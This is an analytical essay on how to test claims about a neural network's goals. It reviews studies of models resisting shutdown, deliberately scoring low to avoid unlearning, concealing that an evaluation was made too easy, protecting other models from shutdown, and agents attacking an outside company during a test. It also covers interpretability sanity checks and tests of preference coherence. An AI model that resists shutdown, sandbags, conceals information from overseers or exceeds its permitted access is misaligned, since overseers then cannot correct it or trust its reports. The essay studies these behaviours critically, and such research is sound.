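The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to the second set. The evidence that documents about bad AI make a model behave badly is weaker. With two options, a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean only that the model had a weaker preference between them. The error estimates cover variation across eight prompt wordings, not across repeated training runs, so they do not measure how much two models trained on identical data might differ.

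After further training to make all four models helpful and safe, the one trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the one with unchanged data. One would expect the opposite if models simply imitated the behaviour described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest, citing earlier work, that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. That may be right, but they applied this explanation after seeing the result.

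Researchers could train the models four times with different stories, but biologists cannot rerun the evolution of bluebirds under different conditions. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a powerful chip, even though the models were small by current standards. Repeating the training of the largest models would take far more computing.

Copies of a finished network are much easier to test than living animals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can know every weight, calculate the output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly and intervene at any point in the network. Andersson had to allow for the effects of handling his widowbirds, but Langosco and colleagues could compare the same agent's estimates with and without a coin on the screen.

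These advantages do not guarantee a correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between predicting a network's outputs and describing the steps that produce them, and a goal attribution could predict the outputs without correctly describing the steps. Saphra also warns that interventions can put a network in conditions so unlike its training that it behaves erratically. A researcher might then mistake the erratic behavior for part of how the network normally works.

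### Networks that talk about goals

Human writing includes many characters who lie, plot and fear death, and a language model trained on it can produce what such a character would say. If a model writes that it does not want anyone to shut it down, it may therefore be imitating those characters rather than expressing a goal of its own. Biologists never have to consider this explanation for an animal's behavior, such as the attacks by Barash's bluebirds on a stuffed male.

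Summerfield and colleagues compare language models to an actor who convincingly plays a gangster. We learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage. In many experiments on scheming, researchers give the model a role in an invented company and write the story so that blackmail or sabotage is the obvious next step. A model that takes that step has shown that it can continue the story.

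The comparison has limits, because an actor has a life outside the theatre, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a language model. Imitation can also do real damage, as it would if a model with access to a company's email sent an employee a threat because a character in its position would. Summerfield and colleagues themselves note that models might copy human methods of deception from their training text. But if a model is imitating a character, it may not behave the same way in a different role.

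The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is an incomplete record of what produced the answer. In studies that Summerfield and colleagues describe, hints often changed a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The same doubts about imitation apply to treating this reasoning as direct evidence of the model's goals.

Language models also differ from animals in that they can read a description of the values their developers want them to have, whereas no bluebird knows what natural selection favours. The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes this point against comparisons with evolution, but adds that a model that understands those values may not act on them, since it could memorise the description and still play characters who reject it. A model's accurate description of its intended goals is therefore weak evidence that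 it has them. According to the post, later training can connect the values to the model's behaviour, at least to a large extent.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an attempt to separate a character's goals from the model's own. Researchers gave models a story about Alpha, who had an investment portfolio, and told them that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. In some versions, hiding information helped Alpha but lowered the model's score. Both incentives affected whether the models preferred to report the information, but the score had more effect. In one model, Gemma, the score shifted the preference by about 6 percentage points, while Alpha's gains shifted it by 1. In another, Qwen, the shifts were 11 and 3 points.

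The researchers call this comparison exploratory, partly because the two incentives were not equally large. The comparison also does not fully rule out imitation. Human writing depicts many people who care about their test scores, and a model told that it is being scored may be imitating one of them.

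## How can a goal read into a network be tested?

A claim about a network's goal is testable if it predicts something that a rival explanation does not. "The model wants to survive" explains why a language model might resist a shutdown, but so does "the model thought it should finish its work first". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require every explanation of a network to be falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions. They also want it to refer to real parts of the network and to trace the causes of the network's behaviour step by step. Most goal attributions do neither. "It is after the coin" names no part of the CoinRun agent, so at best it is a falsifiable claim about behaviour.

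Researchers have tested claims about a network's goal by changing a model's instructions, giving a network new problems, analysing random networks for comparison, and asking the same question in different formats.

### Did the models want to survive?

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, reported that some language models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. One possible reason is that they valued their survival. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda considered a more mundane one. The user had asked the models both to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran five versions of a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each.

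| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that allowing the shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

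They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the failures include harmless responses such as handing in the answers early.

Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials when the experimenters said they would wipe and replace it, which is when a model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted most. Its true rate of resistance in that version of the experiment is therefore probably below 0.3%. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also never resisted in 500 trials under the clearer instructions.

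Clear instructions could hide a weaker desire to survive, because a model may have that desire and still obey. The version with the late shutdown reduces this problem because it used the original instructions. Once the task was done, a model that only wanted to finish it would have no reason to resist shutdown, while a model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason as before. All three models complied every time, though the test would still miss a desire too weak to outweigh a plain request.

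The models may also not have believed the threat. In a third of the failures without a warning, Gemini wondered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the smaller number of failures after a warning, it did so 89% of the time. If a model thinks the shutdown is pretend, neither its compliance nor its resistance is much evidence about whether it wants to survive.

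A reader objected that the models were not confused but had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, as it would with almost any task. The reader said they resisted until an explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning. If so, clearer instructions would fix one case but leave the reasoning in place. One of the researchers replied that explaining the results requires only a model that follows instructions and notices that this shutdown would prevent this task.

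The experiments cannot settle that disagreement, because both accounts predict that a model will resist only while its task is unfinished and will obey a clear order. The accounts differ about other situations, so researchers could give models long tasks without mentioning shutdown and see whether the models take precautions against it anyway.

Palisade's clarified instructions did not remove the resistance completely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions in their version of the test and found them less effective than their own, so the figure of 100% holds for particular wordings. Palisade later published a much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes resisted. How often they resisted depended on how strong and clear the instruction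 was, as one would expect if unclear instructions were the cause.

Another of Palisade's results is harder to explain that way. Developers put standing instructions in a "system prompt", which is supposed to take priority over what the user writes. If the models were only unsure which instruction took priority, they should have obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown more often when it was in the system prompt, but they obeyed it less often. Perhaps models give most weight to whichever message contains the task. Researchers could check this by moving the task to the system prompt too.

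### What did the experimenter change?

An experimenter who removes one possible motive may weaken others without noticing. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, 2026) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek R1 answered arithmetic questions. R1 read that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not release it and would make it unlearn things. It can score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of trials it scored 50% or less.

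Kroiz and Singh concluded that confusion fully explained these low scores, which look like an attempt to avoid the unlearning. R1's written reasoning often included a quoted sentence saying that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, followed by the conclusion that they were asking for a low score. When Kroiz and Singh wrote two clearer versions, R1's share of low scores fell to 6.5% in one and 4.2% in the other, and the share for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. They were less sure about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

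The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Kroiz and Singh removed the misleading sentence, but they also made the document longer. In one version they added a comment that models should ignore the passage about the consequences, and in the other they moved that passage to a list of past changes at the end. A model trying to avoid the unlearning might also score higher if it paid less attention to that passage. Deleting only the misleading sentence would distinguish between the two explanations.

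Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Why Did My Model Do That?* that an experimenter cannot easily tell what a change to a prompt really changes. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence. In their most detailed case, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It found in the company's files that the main customer was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email.

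| Change to the files or instructions | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless content in place of the surveillance | 0% |
| No ethically troubling content | 35% |
| Assurance that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Statement that the company's work is legal | 56% |
| No mention that the process is automatic | 51% |
| Several changes together | about 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect, but no single motive explains the warnings. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An experimenter who tests each motive separately can therefore miss one that matters.

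The model's choice also depended on who would read the email. It gave a warning in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If the model's goal were only to expose wrongdoing, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator more often. Singh and colleagues infer that Kimi was protecting people about to make a decision with money at stake. But the pattern would look much the same if the model had learned from human writing which readers normally receive such disclosures.

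They did better at excluding a rival explanation in a test of DeepSeek R1. The model found a note whose writer admitted making an evaluation too easy. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs when the writer was an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when the writer was an employee. R1 might have been trying to stay consistent with its earlier self, or it might just have trusted its own note more. Greater trust should have led it to doubt the employee's note much more often, but it expressed doubt at similar rates, 16.6% for the employee and 12.2% for the earlier copy. When the researchers kept removing sentences about the earlier copy from R1's reasoning as it wrote, concealment fell to 33.0%, so those thoughts contributed to the behaviour but did not fully explain it.

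Researchers can often suggest several motives for a model's behaviour but have no evidence to distinguish between them. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing something like "AI solidarity". The behaviour increased when the models had information that other models were present, but all three explanations predict that. Putting a person in the other model's place would be more informative, because a general aversion to harm should lead the model to protect the person too, whereas solidarity among AIs should not.

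In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. But the agents might instead have wanted the answers, followed one another's lead, or believed that the attack was part of the assignment. If they ignored answers they could easily have taken, that would be evidence against the idea that they wanted the answers. To exclude the other two explanations, researchers would probably have to repeat the test in a sealed copy of the system, with some agents working alone and others clearly ordered not to interfere with outside systems.

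### How much can new cases show?

Suppose the coin was always at the end of the level during an agent's training. If the agent is trying to get the coin, we expect it to collect the coin in 95% of levels where the coin has been moved. If it is only trying to reach the end of the level, we expect it to collect the coin by accident in 20% of them. We test it on 20 of these changed levels, and it collects the coin in 5.

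For each success, we divide the 20% that one explanation predicted by the other's 95%. For each failure, we divide 80% by 5%. Multiplying the results gives

(0.20/0.95)^5 × (0.80/0.05)^15 ≈ 5 × 10^14

The results favour "it heads for the end" by about 500 trillion to one, although both explanations fitted the training levels equally well.

The calculation assumes that the 20 levels are independent. If they are four layouts, each in five nearly identical copies, the agent has in effect succeeded once and failed three times, and the odds fall to about 860 to one. Felsenstein found the same mistake in comparisons among related species. The calculation also compares only two explanations. If the agent would collect 20% of the coins by wandering at random, we cannot tell from the results whether it wanders or heads for the end.

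Someone who still believes that the agent is after the coin could say that it is clumsy in unfamiliar levels and should succeed only 30% of the time. With that figure, the odds are almost exactly even. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a criterion for such rescues, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They prefer explanations that are hard to vary, and they score an explanation E by

log P(data | E) − k(E)

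The first term is higher when the explanation makes the known data more probable, and k(E) is higher when the explanation is more complicated. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. The explanation "it is after the coin" is easy to vary once the new results are in, because adding "but it is clumsy in changed levels" makes those results far more probable and lengthens the explanation by only a few words.

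The edited explanation may now score better, but it only accounts for results we already knew. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also value what they call fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when it was proposed. If the agent is clumsy, it should also run into more monsters and fall into more pits. The real CoinRun agents still got past the obstacles, which counts against clumsiness. This check is easier to apply than the formula because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit, different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

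### Finding meaning in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using methods common at the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A scanner measures so many spots that some will match any pattern by chance, and the methods did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a similar problem, because many of their methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

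One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first network's internal activity into "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and researchers hope that each stands for something recognisable, such as legal language. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers have a language model read the passages that activate a feature and describe it. To score the description, they show a language model passages with certain words marked and ask it to judge, from the description alone, whether the marked words activate the feature.

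Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of about the same size. The descriptions for trained and random networks had similar scores in the largest model, but the scores differed more in the smaller models.

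A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still reacts in a regular way to each word. One of its features might respond only to the word "bank", and a description of it as a "bank" feature would score well. When Heap and colleagues replaced the words with fresh random noise each time, the scores dropped to about chance, so the method does need some regularity. They also found that features throughout the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The scores did not capture this difference.

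In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders themselves. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of the features it finds are wrong.

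Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, fixing some components at random values or keeping them close to random ones. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions matched their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On editing a model's knowledge through its features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The restricted versions still learned something, because the researchers trained their remaining components, and in one version the "random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. The result is stronger evidence that the usual scores are poor at distinguishing real features from arbitrary ones than that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

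Neither group looked for goals, but their results are relevant to researchers who do. If a researcher reports a feature that represents "the wish to survive", the same method might find an equally suggestive feature in a network without that wish, just as the genome scans that Pavlidis and colleagues tried gave suggestive results in populations without selection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a random network, a network with some random layers, or a partly trained copy. If the model resists shutdown, a copy saved before it began to do so would be especially useful. If the feature is equally strong in that copy, it cannot by itself explain the resistance.

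### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

A comparison with random networks can show that an explanation reflects something the network learned, but several incompatible explanations may pass that test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for the candidate explanations to be listed. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

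Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of this network that could each do the whole job alone, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per part, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then started with two possible procedures and looked for places in the network that behaved as each procedure required, even when the researchers altered the network's internal activity. Both procedures passed this test, in a total of 159 different ways.

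The number of explanations of the first kind grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had only one explanation of that kind. Although the procedures did differ, these totals exaggerate the disagreement about how the network works, because the same procedure in two places counts as two explanations.

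The problem also arises without such exhaustive searches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that analysed the same kind of model on the same task and proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other, though both seemed valid.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if all of them let us predict and control it. This is reasonable for "exclusive or", which has only four combinations of inputs, because every explanation gives the right answer for all four. But a goal attribution also has to cover situations that nobody has tried. If two accounts of a network's goal fit everything observed so far, researchers need to find a situation where the accounts predict different behavior before choosing between them.

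### Do preferences survive a change of question?

If a network has a goal, its choices should be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by making 23 language models choose between two events at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

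They then gave each event x an average value μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the scaled difference in value into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of values predicts most choices, the preferences are coherent.

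Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If a coin toss decided each choice, a quarter of all sets of three would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some models value themselves above humans.

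The low rate of cycles rules out random answers, but a very simple rule could produce it too. A program that always chose the shorter description would have no cycles, yet nobody would say it valued brevity the way a person values a friend. The models were certainly doing something more complicated, but coherence shows only that a model ranks the descriptions consistently, not whether the ranking guides what it does elsewhere.

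Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international surveys of attitudes to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its words. These changes should not affect an opinion, but they often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the same surveys.

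Khan and colleagues also repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work, but added the option to say that neither outcome was better. They report that the main findings did not hold up. A forced choice can reveal a preference that is consistent but tiny. For example, a person who has to choose between two equally good seats might usually take the left one, but would probably say it doesn't matter if given that option.

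A model's stated indifference can also be misleading, because developers train models to give acceptable answers. A model asked whether to save lives in the United States or Nigeria may answer that all lives are equal, regardless of how it would divide resources between the two countries in a task. The two studies are compatible if models answer consistently within one format but differently in another. To test this, researchers could estimate a model's values from forced choices and use them to predict its choices in a different format, and then its actions in a task where it has to give something up to get the outcome it prefers.

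Singh and colleagues' study of Kimi includes a small comparison of this kind. When asked to justify its changes to the email, Kimi mentioned protecting investors in every case, legal duties in 97% and ethics in 84%. When asked to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first. When asked why it had wanted to tell investors in particular, it chose protecting them over holding the company to account in all 70 cases. The questions differed, so the answers don't necessarily contradict each other. But removing the human rights motive changed Kimi's behaviour most, so only the ranking matched the experiments. Without those experiments, the researchers could not have known which answer to believe.
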